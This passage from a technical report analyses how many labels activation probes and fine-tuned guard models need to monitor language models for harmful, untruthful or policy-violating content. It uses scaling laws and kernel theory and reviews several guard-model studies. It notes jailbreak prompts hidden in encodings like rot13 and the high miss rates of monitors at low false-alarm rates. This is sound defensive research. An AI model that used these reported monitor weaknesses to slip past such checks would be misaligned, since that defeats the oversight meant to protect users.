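Wu and Wei work through an example on the truth task. A team has up to 10,000 labels for each Qwen2.5 model from 0.5B to 7B and wants a probe error of 0.13. It can collect more labels for the 7B model or move to the 14B model. When the laws are fitted only to those measurements, the forecast is 14,900 labels for 7B and 7,230 for 14B. Wu and Wei compare the computing needed to run the examples through each model by multiplying parameters, in billions, by labels. The result is about 113,000 for 7B and 107,000 for 14B, so 14B needs slightly less computing. Fitting the laws to all the data gives similar forecasts of about 13,000 and 6,900 labels.

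The measurements confirm the choice but contradict the first of the two forecasts. The 7B model needed 16,000 labels to reach 0.15, so the forecast of 14,900 cannot be enough for 0.13. The error comes from the shared constant B, which puts the 7B model's halfway point at about 1,240 labels, whereas the model's own curve puts it at 2,132. Using the model's own halfway point raises the forecast to about 22,000 labels. The 14B forecast looks sound, since that model reached 0.15 with 3,700 labels and 0.10 with 17,000.

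If labels are the main expense, the choice between models is easier than the cost comparison suggests. The labels describe the texts, so a team can reuse all 10,000 of them with the 14B model, whose probe needs fewer than that. If the team stayed with the 7B model, it would have to buy at least 6,000 more. Many teams, however, cannot choose the model they monitor. A team that runs a second, larger model only to read its activations has to pay for running that model, so the probe is no longer nearly free.

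### How well the laws extrapolate

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured probe error and 97% were within 0.05. Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so a fair baseline is to assume no change from the last model to the next. This baseline came within 25% of the true error in 49% of cases, compared with 72% for the size law. The law's advantage grows with the gap in model size. When fitted to the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models, it predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the baseline.

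Predictions of whole learning curves were less accurate, with 47% of the points on the next model's curve predicted to within 0.02. Estimating how much more labels would reduce error requires extending the curve to larger n, which has had mixed results. After fitting Qwen2.5's learning curves on up to 100,000 labels, Wu and Wei predicted the error at a million labels to within 0.02 in 52% of cases for the all-layer probe and 76% for the last-token probe.

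A difference of 0.02 in probe error can considerably change the number of labels needed. For the 7B model on the truth task, the fitted formula gives 7,900 labels for a probe error of 0.15, 13,000 for 0.13 and 32,000 for 0.11.

The laws are more useful for choosing between more labels and a larger model. Of 45 cases where one was clearly cheaper, the laws led to the right choice in 33. The rule of moving to a larger model once the current curve had flattened was right in 26. Another rule was to fit a power law with a floor to the current model's own curve and buy labels if the fitted curve reached the target. It was right in only 18, but it ignores cost, so its poor score does not come entirely from bad forecasts.

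Deployed chatbots are trained further after the base model, which shifts the learning curve. Wu and Wei fitted the last-token laws to the Qwen2.5 base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The predicted error was too high in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. A team that plans with base-model constants would probably buy more labels than it needs.

### From probe error to misclassification error

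A probe error of 0.05 does not mean that the probe gets 5% of texts wrong. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart, and the two classes are equally common. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and misclassification error = Φ(−d/2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and the threshold lies midway between the centres. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33, which gives a misclassification error of about 12%.

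| Probe error | AUROC | Misclassification error | Harmful texts missed when 1% of harmless texts trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 21% | 77% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 18% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 7% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

For general harm, the 7B model needs 920 labels to reach a probe error of 0.10 and 19,000 to reach 0.05. If the bell curves are roughly accurate, this 21-fold increase in labels lowers the misclassification error only from 18% to 12%.

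The last column matters most to a company that blocks users automatically, because it cannot tolerate many false alarms. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The mean AUROC was above 0.91 on data unlike the training set. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they tested caught 55%. The bell curves would predict about a third at an AUROC of 0.91, which is somewhat too low here.

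Detection rates predicted from AUROC using bell curves can be too high or too low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports on monitors for AI agents that combine activations with observable signals. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, for which the bell curves predict 78% detection at a 5% false-positive rate, but it caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%. Part of that gap may come from a cautious threshold. On a set of unfamiliar requests, another monitor with an AUROC of 0.943 caught 71% at an actual false-positive rate of 2.1%, compared with a predicted 58%. Neither reached the 80% that the study had required in advance. A team that cares about a particular false-positive rate should measure detection at that rate and treat any conversion from AUROC as a rough guide.

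The form of the label law also seems to hold for the share of positive examples that a probe misses at a 1% false-positive rate. Wu and Wei refitted the law to this share, changing the chance level from 0.5 to 0.99. The refitted law was typically off by between 0.022 and 0.058 for the all-layer probe and between 0.021 and 0.043 for the last-token probe, not much worse than for probe error.

### What kernel theory predicts for probe error

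The last-token probe is a linear classifier on fixed features, so kernel theory applies to it fairly directly. The all-layer probe takes a maximum over tokens, and which token gives the maximum can change with the weights. It is not a kernel classifier for that reason, so its g = 1 is not evidence for or against the theory.

The assumptions of Cui and colleagues also determine the AUROC. The chance that the learned scores put a random harmful text below a random harmless one depends only on η, the squared correlation between learned and true scores:

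probe error = 1/2 − (2/π) arcsin(√(η/2)) ≈ (1 − η)/π.

When the misalignment 1 − η is small, misclassification error is about √(1 − η)/π, so probe error is roughly π times the square of misclassification error. For example, a misclassification error of 4.5% corresponds to a probe error of 0.006. The curve for probe error is therefore twice as steep on log-log axes as the curve for misclassification error, and a team that applied the exponent from one curve to the other would badly misjudge how much labelled data it needs.

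Boundary noise, which arises when reviewers disagree on borderline texts, affects the learning curve for probe error less than the curve for misclassification. It adds a floor to probe error, but the excess above the floor stays proportional to 1 − η, so the curve doesn't cross over from a slow rate to a fast one. For ridge, the predicted exponent is 2αm/(1+2αm) with m = min(r, 1), with or without this noise. For a max-margin classifier with clean labels, the exponent is double the earlier one, which gives 2αm/(1+αm) with m = min(r, 1/2).

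Setting these expressions equal to the measured 0.61 gives αr ≈ 0.78 for ridge and 0.44 for max-margin. For comparison, αr was about 0.40 for the clothes and 0.64 for the handwritten digits. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty is neither ridge nor max-margin, but both fitted values are plausible. These values are weak evidence for the theory, because almost any g below 1 would correspond to some value of αr. A real test would estimate α and r from the activations first and then predict g.

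The finite number of features also complicates the comparison. With enough labels, the ridge curve for misclassification error should steepen towards 1/√n, so the exponent for probe error should rise towards 1. A single g fitted from 32 to a million labels averages over both regimes. The estimate of g is also not very precise, ranging from 0.54 to 0.79 across the five families and from 0.41 to 0.81 in fits to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes.

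From the 0.5B to the 72B model, the last-token probe grows from 896 weights to 8,192, yet its halfway point on the truth task falls from about 1,800 labels to 15. The larger model's activations seem to represent truth along directions that are easier to find. This agrees well with the theory, which emphasizes variance and alignment over the raw number of features.

The curve is shallower at the beginning than later on. In the label law, the slope of the remaining distance on log-log axes is g times the share of the distance already covered, so at the halfway point it is g/2. A team that fitted a power law to a pilot near that point would get an exponent half as large as the later one, and would greatly overestimate the labels it needs.

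### What causes the floor

In kernel theory with clean labels and infinitely many features, the error has no floor. The floor in the probe laws is defined as the error at a million labels, so it may include some error that more labels would remove. For general harm on the 7B model, the floor is 0.023, but the formula with g = 0.42 still gives 0.028 at a million labels. On the truth task, the gap between the formula and the floor at a million labels is negligible for the last-token probe, and the floor needs another explanation.

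Wrong labels are one possible cause of the error floor. If a share p of the test labels flips at random, the measured probe error cannot fall much below p. Disagreement over borderline texts has a smaller effect, because it rarely swaps texts that are far apart. When such disagreement sets a floor of 9.7% on misclassification error, it sets a floor of only 0.029 on probe error.

Label errors are in the dataset, so they should affect every model alike. On the truth task, the all-layer probe's error at a million labels falls from 0.18 on the 0.5B model to 0.056 on the 72B model, with the same test set. Label errors can therefore explain at most a third of the 0.5B model's error floor. On general harm, the fitted floor for the 72B model is about 0.01, which is surprisingly low given that an automatic check had flagged 5.26% of the pairs as doubtful, mostly because the harmful request seemed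 too mild. The probe may have learned to recognise which request in each pair Claude wrote as the harmful one, even where a reviewer would be unsure of the label.

Label noise is most likely to matter for policy violation, because the labels come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language-model judges. The floor for this task also falls slowly with model size (s = 0.16 on Qwen2.5 and 0.04 on Gemma-4), as expected if label noise caused part of the floor.

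A second explanation is that the activations lack the necessary information. If a small model never learned which army an obscure person served in, no number of labels will let a probe recover that fact. In the jailbreak task, one example in five hides the request in an encoding such as rot13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. If the model cannot decode the request, its activations contain little information about it for the probe to use.

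*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) extends the theory to this case. It analyses a linear classifier that sees one set of Gaussian features while the labels depend on another, correlated set. The part of the true score that the visible features cannot reproduce linearly acts like boundary noise. With unlimited labels, η rises only to the share of the true score's variance that those features capture. The last-token probe on the OLMo-3 7B model had an error of 0.111 at a million labels. If missing information caused all of that error, the activations would capture about 66% of the variance. For the 32B model, which had an error of 0.072, they would capture 78%.

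Measurements during pre-training support the same conclusion. On OLMo-3 7B, the probe's error with a million labels fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. The test set and the number of probe weights stayed the same, so the improvement must come from what the model had learned or how it represented that knowledge.

Wu and Wei tried to separate missing knowledge from missing agreement in the sycophancy task by keeping only facts for which a small Qwen2.5 model judged both the true and the false version correctly. Only about one pair in eight passed. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass one in four, so some of the surviving facts may be lucky guesses.

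The third candidate, the linear readout, does not seem to be the problem for the last-token vector on the truth task. A linear probe would miss an answer that the activations contain in a form no weighted sum can extract, but replacing the probe with a small neural network on the same vector lowered AUROC at a million labels by an average of 0.001 to 0.004 across 13 base models.

Changing which layers or token positions the probe reads makes more difference. With 100,000 labels, using the best layer instead of the last one lowered the probe error by 0.018 to 0.085. At a million labels, the all-layer probe beat the last-token probe by 0.08 on the 0.5B model, but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. So in small models, part of the last-token floor exists because the probe does not read information at other tokens or layers. A team whose curve has flattened should try other layers and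 positions before ordering more labels, since trying them takes only some computing.

### Other probe learning curves

Few other studies cover a wide range of label counts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied the start of the curve, from 1 to 150 positive examples. On a spam-detection task, probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positives, though not at every step up in size. The effect was strongest with ten positives or fewer. This agrees with the label law's prediction that larger models need fewer labels, on a task and model family that Wu and Wei did not use.

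Training sets with the same n can also differ in their mix of positive and negative labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives and many more negatives (1,750 for spam). The extra negatives raised the best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.045 with 1 to 10 positives, but made no difference on average with 50 to 150. Every label counts equally in the label law because its training data are balanced.

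McKenzie and colleagues found that the best probe design depends on the amount of training data, as it does on the truth task. A probe that averages activations over all tokens did best on small training sets, while probes that learn which tokens to emphasise needed more data to catch up. They also started with a probe trained on synthetic conversations and added examples from the datasets where they would use it. As few as 32 of these examples improved the AUROC. A power law fitted to one pool of similar labels could not have predicted this, because the new labels improved the probe more than further synthetic ones would have.

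Last-token probes did well in the study by Wu and Wei, but in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) their AUROC averaged only 72.0%, against 92.5% for probes that take a maximum over all tokens. The 2026 study used probes to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful, and the last-token probe was worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. The position of the token probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Wu and Wei read a fixed token that follows the whole text, where the model is about to reply. In the reasoning traces, the probe's output changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a reading at any single token was unreliable.

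Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on how the probe's output changes during the reasoning. Its AUROC on a different safety dataset rose steeply up to a few thousand training examples and hardly at all after that, so another ten thousand labels of the same kind would have improved it little.

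## Fine-tuned guard models and the limits of a fixed kernel

A probe reads activations that never change, so a team needs to measure α and r only once. Fine-tuning a guard model changes the weights that produce the activations. Suppose a policy depends on the hundredth eigenfeature. With α = 1.5, that feature has a thousandth of the variance of the first, so the policy is hard to learn. If fine-tuning multiplies the feature by 30, its variance grows 900-fold, to nearly that of the first feature, and the policy becomes easy to learn. Exponents measured before fine-tuning would then describe a harder problem than the one the guard solves.

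### Lazy training and feature learning

Write f(x; θ) for the guard's score on text x when its weights are θ, and θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning. If the weights move only slightly, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient ∇f lists how much the score changes for a small change in each weight. Apart from the starting score, this is a linear rule. Its features are the entries of the gradient, and its weights are the changes θ − θ₀. A guard with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion such features, and their inner product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀) is the neural tangent kernel.

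*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) says that training shows kernel behaviour if the linear approximation holds and the gradients stay roughly as they were at the start. Theorists call this lazy training. In feature learning, the gradients change substantially, and the kernel changes with them.

If fine-tuning is lazy, the theory from the earlier sections applies, but α and r must come from the tangent kernel. Values measured on a probe's input activations belong to another kernel and could be quite different.

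Language models trained from scratch are not lazy. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) tracked which eigenfeatures of the current kernel were reducing the loss as Llama 2 models trained on short stories. Learning moved steadily towards low-variance features, and larger models got further. Feature learning sustained this shift by enlarging the gradients as training advanced, whereas models with frozen features stalled. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been through this process and usually uses far fewer examples, so it could be much lazier.

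### Faster training from the same labels

*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses a very simple network whose features can change. The first layer combines the eigenfeatures of the initial kernel into new features, and the second layer weights them. A setting γ controls how fast the first layer learns. As γ goes to zero, the features freeze and the network becomes a kernel method. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), found that real networks improved with computing power at substantially different rates from those its frozen-feature model predicted.

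A short calculation gives the new exponent. After t training steps, a lazy network has learned the features with variance above about 1/t, which are the first K = t^(1/α). The remaining features carry K^(−2αr) of the variance of the true score, so the squared error falls as t^(−2r). With feature learning, the second layer's weights grow as they fit the rule, and this enlarges the kernel, which speeds up training. If the squared error falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), and t steps do the work of t^(2−χ) lazy steps. The squared error is then t^(−2r(2−χ)), which has to equal t^(−χ). Solving for χ gives

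χ = 4r/(1 + 2r) for r below 1/2.

When r is above 1/2, the true rule lies inside the RKHS, so its squared weights have a finite sum and the kernel stops growing. In this case, feature learning lowers the error by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at 2r.

| r | Exponent in training steps, lazy | Exponent with feature learning | Steps to halve the squared error, lazy | Steps with feature learning |
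|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.25 | × 141 | × 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | × 5.7 | × 3.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | × 2.4 | × 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | × 1.8 | × 1.8 |

The hardest rules gain most, with an exponent that nearly doubles. Bordelon and colleagues compared the prediction with real nonlinear networks and found it accurate for artificial functions on a circle and for a million generated images of handwritten digits. On five million generated photographs, where r was only about 0.04, the network followed the predicted slope at first and then improved faster.

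These exponents are in training steps, and the network saw new examples at every step. An appendix covers the case that matters for a label budget, in which the network reuses a fixed set of n examples until training converges. The squared error then falls as n^(−2α·min(r, 1)) whether or not the features change. A growing kernel speeds up training, but n labels still determine only about n weights.

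This result is rather discouraging for anyone who hopes fine-tuning will make up for a small dataset, but it depends on the model's assumptions. The targets are noiseless numerical scores instead of harmful-or-harmless labels, and the network can only recombine the features it started with. The results on photographs suggest that real networks can do more than that.

Some fine-tuning runs may also end before feature learning has much effect. In the theory, the faster rate begins after about γ^(−1/(1−χ)) steps. With r = 0.2 and all constants set to 1, that is about 200 steps for γ = 0.1 and 46,000 steps for γ = 0.01.

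Even if the initial exponents give the wrong slope, they may help a team choose a base model. In the theory, a network with a larger r before training also learns faster once its features start to change. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs more testing.

### Rules built from other rules

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, study data for which a network has to build new features in layers. They generate each artificial text from its label. One of m rules replaces the label with a short string of symbols, further rules replace each of those symbols, and after L levels the result is a string of tokens. The classifier must infer the label from the tokens alone.

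If all rules are equally common, the error stays high until n reaches about v·m^L, where v is the number of different symbols at each level, and then drops quickly. With v = m = 25 and two levels, the drop comes at around 16,000 examples. The curve is a sigmoid, so it has no constant slope to measure.

Some real expressions are more common than others, so Cagnetta and colleagues also let the rules at one level follow Zipf's law, with the probability of the k-th most common rule proportional to k^(−(1+z)). The network learns a rule once the number of training examples, n, times the rule's probability exceeds about v·m^(L−1). It therefore learns the rules down to a rank proportional to n^(1/(1+z)). The remaining rules have a total probability proportional to n^(−z/(1+z)), and after a long early phase the error falls at this rate. For z = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so halving the error takes four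 times as many labels. Convolutional networks trained on the artificial texts followed the predicted curves closely.

This exponent depends on how often the unusual expressions occur, and not on α or r. A pilot in the early phase would also mislead a team, because the flat curve would suggest that more labels don't help when they would soon start to. Guard models may skip most of the early phase, since pretraining has already taught them how words combine into meanings, but the theory covers only networks trained from scratch.

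A theory of this kind now exists for real text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurable properties of text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with the number of training tokens. The properties are how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions agreed well with results from models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. The theory covers next-token prediction, and there seems to be no equivalent formula for harm labels yet.

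### When fine-tuning does behave like a kernel

To test kernel behaviour directly, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 labelled examples per class. They compared the result with a kernel classifier built from the model's initial gradients. On 12 of the tasks, the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On 8 of those 12, fine-tuning also met both conditions for kernel behaviour.

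The thresholds for the two conditions were generous. The linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel could double in size and still count as fixed. The accuracies are easier to interpret.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 labels per class | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuned, 64 | Kernel, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
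| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |

The wording of the task made a large difference. In these experiments the model filled in a blank, for example by choosing "great" or "terrible" after a film review. When the researchers attached a new classification layer instead, the kernel fell behind fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap had been only 3. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the prompt turns the task into something the model already does well from pretraining, a very wide model needs only a small adjustment, so its training stays lazy. When classifying questions by type, where the kernel did badly, the prompt added little more than a colon.

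A guard that reads a policy and answers "harmful" or "unharmful" looks like a good candidate for lazy training, except that it has to compare the policy with the content, and comparisons were harder for the kernel. On five of the six sentence-pair tasks, fine-tuning's lead over the kernel grew between 16 and 64 labels per class, as one would expect if the features move more with more labels. Single-sentence tasks did not show this pattern. A guard trained on a few dozen labels may well stay close to its initial kernel, but that is much less safe to assume with several thousand.

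### A guard model's learning curve

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (*Safety Through Reasoning*, 2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, with reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. For each training-set size, they drew four random subsets and averaged the F1 over a range of safety benchmarks.

| Training examples | F1 | 1 − F1 | Log-log slope since the previous row |
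|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.746 | 0.254 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.220 | 0.21 |
| 2,500 | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.10 |

No single power law fits these numbers. A line through the first three points predicts an F1 of about 0.855 at 5,000 examples, three standard deviations above the measured value. Training on the whole dataset gave 0.841, so the curve had flattened by then.

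Most of the early slope probably comes from the number of training steps rather than the number of labels. Llama scored 0.774 before any fine-tuning, so training on 500 examples made it worse. Every run made five passes through its data with 32 examples per step, or about 80 steps for 500 examples and 780 for 5,000. Training on 500 examples for 50 passes, or about 780 steps, raised F1 to 0.828. With equal steps, ten times as many labels raised F1 by little more than 0.01, a log-log slope of 0.03 to 0.04. A team that treated the table as a pure learning curve would have bought thousands of labels when it mainly needed to train for longer.

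The flattening, too, is partly a product of averaging. The next table splits the result by benchmark, using the 50-pass run for 500 examples.

| Benchmark | 500 examples | 5,000 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix test set, prompts | 0.852 | 0.869 | 0.882 |
| WildGuardMix test set, replies | 0.716 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
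| JailbreakBench replies | 0.880 | 0.867 | 0.850 |

Scores were still rising on the test set from the same source as the training data. Scores on SimpleSafetyTests had no room to improve, and more labels seemed to lower scores on JailbreakBench.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that guards that reason need fewer examples than guards that don't. Their guard without reasoning scored 0.832 after training on the whole dataset, about the same as the reasoning guard with 500 examples. This evidence is incomplete, because they report no results for a guard without reasoning on the small subsets, where it might have done just as well. Cutting the reasoning from about 300 tokens to 15 hardly mattered, leaving the average score at 0.841.

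### Reinforcement learning at Meta

Liu and colleagues at Meta had a strong reason to want small training sets, because their reviewers produced roughly 300 labels a week. At that pace, 30,000 labels would take nearly two years, and each round of feedback and correction adds several weeks.

They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on three tasks from Meta's own products, each of which asks whether some content violates a policy. The prompt contains the written policy as well as the content. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, it writes N answers to each prompt, every answer i receives a reward R_i, and training makes an answer more likely in proportion to its advantage,

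A_i = (R_i − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Rewarding only the correct verdict worked badly, because the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for format, length and reasoning quality, and used another language model to judge the reasoning against a rubric. On one task, the rubric reward raised the F1 of a Qwen3 model from 0.49 to 0.61, although the confidence intervals overlap. Because the model also learned from these added rewards, the number of labels understates the supervision it received.

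Reinforcement learning on just 661 examples for one task and 200 for another often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. It also helped models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. After a few thousand supervised examples, it typically added 5 to 15 percentage points of recall at 90% precision, the share of violations caught when nine in ten flagged items are real violations. After tens of thousands, it added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues suggest that heavy supervised training makes the model's outputs so fixed that it no longer explores other answers.

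Sreedhar and colleagues got worse results with the same algorithm, which lowered their guard's average F1 by 1.1%. They started from a model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of a strong teacher model's reasoning and rewarded only the final labels. Either difference could explain the result.

The gains at Meta followed a sigmoid-like curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. On one task, performance was poor with 0.6 to 1.2 billion training tokens, rose sharply at 2.4 billion and levelled off from 4.8 billion. This resembles the hierarchical theory's curve for equally common rules, but the horizontal axis measures how much training the model did rather than how many labelled examples it had. The model can process the same few hundred labelled examples many times, so these curves give no rate exponent for labels. Other settings had effects just as large. On one task, raising the number of answers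 per prompt from 8 to 64 increased recall at 90% precision from 0.17 to 0.65, and raising the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024 increased it from 0.18 to 0.81.

Liu and colleagues reduced the number of examples again in a further experiment. They had an untrained Qwen3 model answer each of 677 training examples six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers differed. They then trained on different subsets.

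| Training set | Examples | F1 (confidence interval) | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) | 0.84 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) | 0.80 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) | 0.90 |

Training on the 61 disagreements worked as well as training on the full set. The formula for the advantage may explain this, because if all N answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the example. Rewards for length and reasoning can still differ between answers, but the verdict affects the advantages only when the model gets some of the N answers right and others wrong.

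Some of the paper's details are inconsistent. The three groups total 703 examples, but the original set had only 677. The paper also says that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, yet F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Its headline hundredfold reduction in labels multiplies a tenfold reduction from reinforcement learning by another from this selection, which the researchers tested on only one task.

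Disagreement filtering could still be very useful, because the team can find disagreements without labels by checking whether the model's answers differ. It could run the model on a few hundred unlabelled texts and send reviewers the 61 disputed ones, which is about a day's work at Meta's rate instead of more than two weeks'.

### Why so few labels can be enough

Pretraining may already have taught the model what the policy forbids, so that the labels only teach it to answer reliably. Results from Meta support this. On one task, Liu and colleagues measured how often at least half of a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised this from 0.72 to 0.82 for a single answer, and from 0.77 to 0.83 for 32 answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model choose correct answers that it could already produce. Llama's score of 0.774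 before any fine-tuning also fits this explanation. A team could test the explanation with a policy about something absent from the pretraining data, such as its internal product codes. If a few hundred labels were no longer enough, the model had learned most of what it needed for the earlier policies during pretraining.

A detailed written policy in the prompt may also replace many labelled examples. Sreedhar and colleagues tested guards on unfamiliar policies. WildGuard, an older guard whose prompt has no place for a policy, had an average F1 of 0.688. Llama scored 0.788 with the policy in its prompt and no fine-tuning, 0.864 after training on 500 examples and 0.878 after training on the whole dataset. WildGuard uses a different base model, so the policy text may not account for the whole 0.10 gap between WildGuard and Llama without fine-tuning. At Meta the policy was part of the task prompt,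 so it probably cannot explain by itself why reinforcement learning needed fewer labels than supervised fine-tuning. Training the same guard with and without the policy text would measure the text's value directly.

A benchmark can also be too easy to show any benefit from more labels. In *PSRT*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several guards on 8,000 examples with written reasoning, then replaced the reasoning with a block of learned vectors that is the same for every text. The change barely affected results on three sets of openly harmful requests. The Qwen3 guard caught 97% before the change and 98% after it, and a guard based on Llama stayed at about 97% and 98%. But on jailbreak prompts, the Qwen3 guard rose from 60% to 84%, while the Llama guard fell from 73% to 61%.

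Saturation explains part of the flat curve in *Safety Through Reasoning*, but it explains Meta's results poorly, because recall at 90% precision was often well below 1. Prior knowledge from pretraining seems the most likely explanation for Meta's results. It would also explain why a few hundred labels might be far too few for a policy with an unusual boundary between allowed and prohibited content.

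### Comparing results across metrics and test sets

None of these guard studies reports misclassification error, the quantity that kernel theory predicts. F1 is the closest substitute. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

1 − F1 = (FP + FN)/(2TP + FP + FN).

When mistakes are few compared with the number of harmful texts, 1 − F1 is roughly the misclassification error divided by twice the share of texts that are harmful. On a single test set, the learning curves for 1 − F1 and misclassification error then have nearly the same log-log slope. At an F1 of 0.75 to 0.84 the match is only rough, and averaging over several benchmarks weakens it further.

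An F1 score measured on one mix of harmful and harmless texts does not carry over to another. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half the texts are harmful, its F1 is 0.92 and its error rate is 7.5%. If one in twenty is harmful, its F1 drops to 0.63, even though its error rate falls to about 5%.

Recall at 90% precision is even more fragile. Guards that reason tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few useful thresholds. Liu and colleagues asked a model to reconsider its first verdict before giving a final one. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 without any new labels, while the area under the precision–recall curve rose only from 0.77 to 0.89. A claim that one method needs a tenth as many labels as another could therefore look quite different on a metric that depends less on the spread of the scores.

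The result for the 61 disagreements holds on both F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, though only for one task. It is also fairly secure that a few hundred examples can bring a pretrained guard close to the performance it reaches with a much larger training set, because two groups found this with different models, training methods and metrics. The plateau at 5,000 examples is not secure, because it disappears on the WildGuardMix test set. The slopes and the tenfold or hundredfold savings are specific to particular tests and training settings, so they are not a sound basis for a team's label budget for its own policy.

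## Rare harms, selected examples and changing inputs

The theory assumes that half of all texts are harmful, that the training examples are independent random draws, and that the classifier will later classify texts from the same source. All three assumptions usually fail when a team filters a real chatbot.

### How rare harmful texts are

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how OpenAI built its moderation classifier in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Among the user prompts they sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained threatening hate. To find a thousand examples of threatening hate by labelling random prompts, a team would have to read about 5.9 million of them, which would take nearly 400 years at 300 labels a week.

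Rates this low are hard to measure. In an experiment in the same paper, random sampling gave 0.09% for self-harm and 0.03% for threats, about twice the rates above. The sample had around 6,000 prompts, so those percentages represent about five prompts for self-harm and two for threats.

Broader categories are more common. In the same random sample, 3.4% of prompts broke at least one of OpenAI's rules. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, put clickbait at under 1% of the ads Google handles. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, found 54 jailbreaks (0.27%) among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because they checked by hand only the prompts that drew a toxic reply from a test model.

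At these rates, misclassification error is a poor guide. A filter that never flags anything has an error of 0.017% on threats. A self-harm filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones has an error of 0.104%, which is 2.6 times the error of a filter that does nothing. What matters to the people handling the flags is precision, the share of flags that are right:

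precision = πR/(πR + (1−π)f),

where π is the share of texts that are harmful, R is the share of those that the filter catches (its recall), and f is the false-positive rate. The table assumes a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | Precision, any harm (3.4%) | Self-harm (0.04%) | Threatening hate (0.017%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 26% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 78% | 60% |

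With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about three in four self-harm flags are false alarms. Probes miss many harmful texts even at a false-positive rate of 1%, and detecting a rare harm requires a much lower rate.

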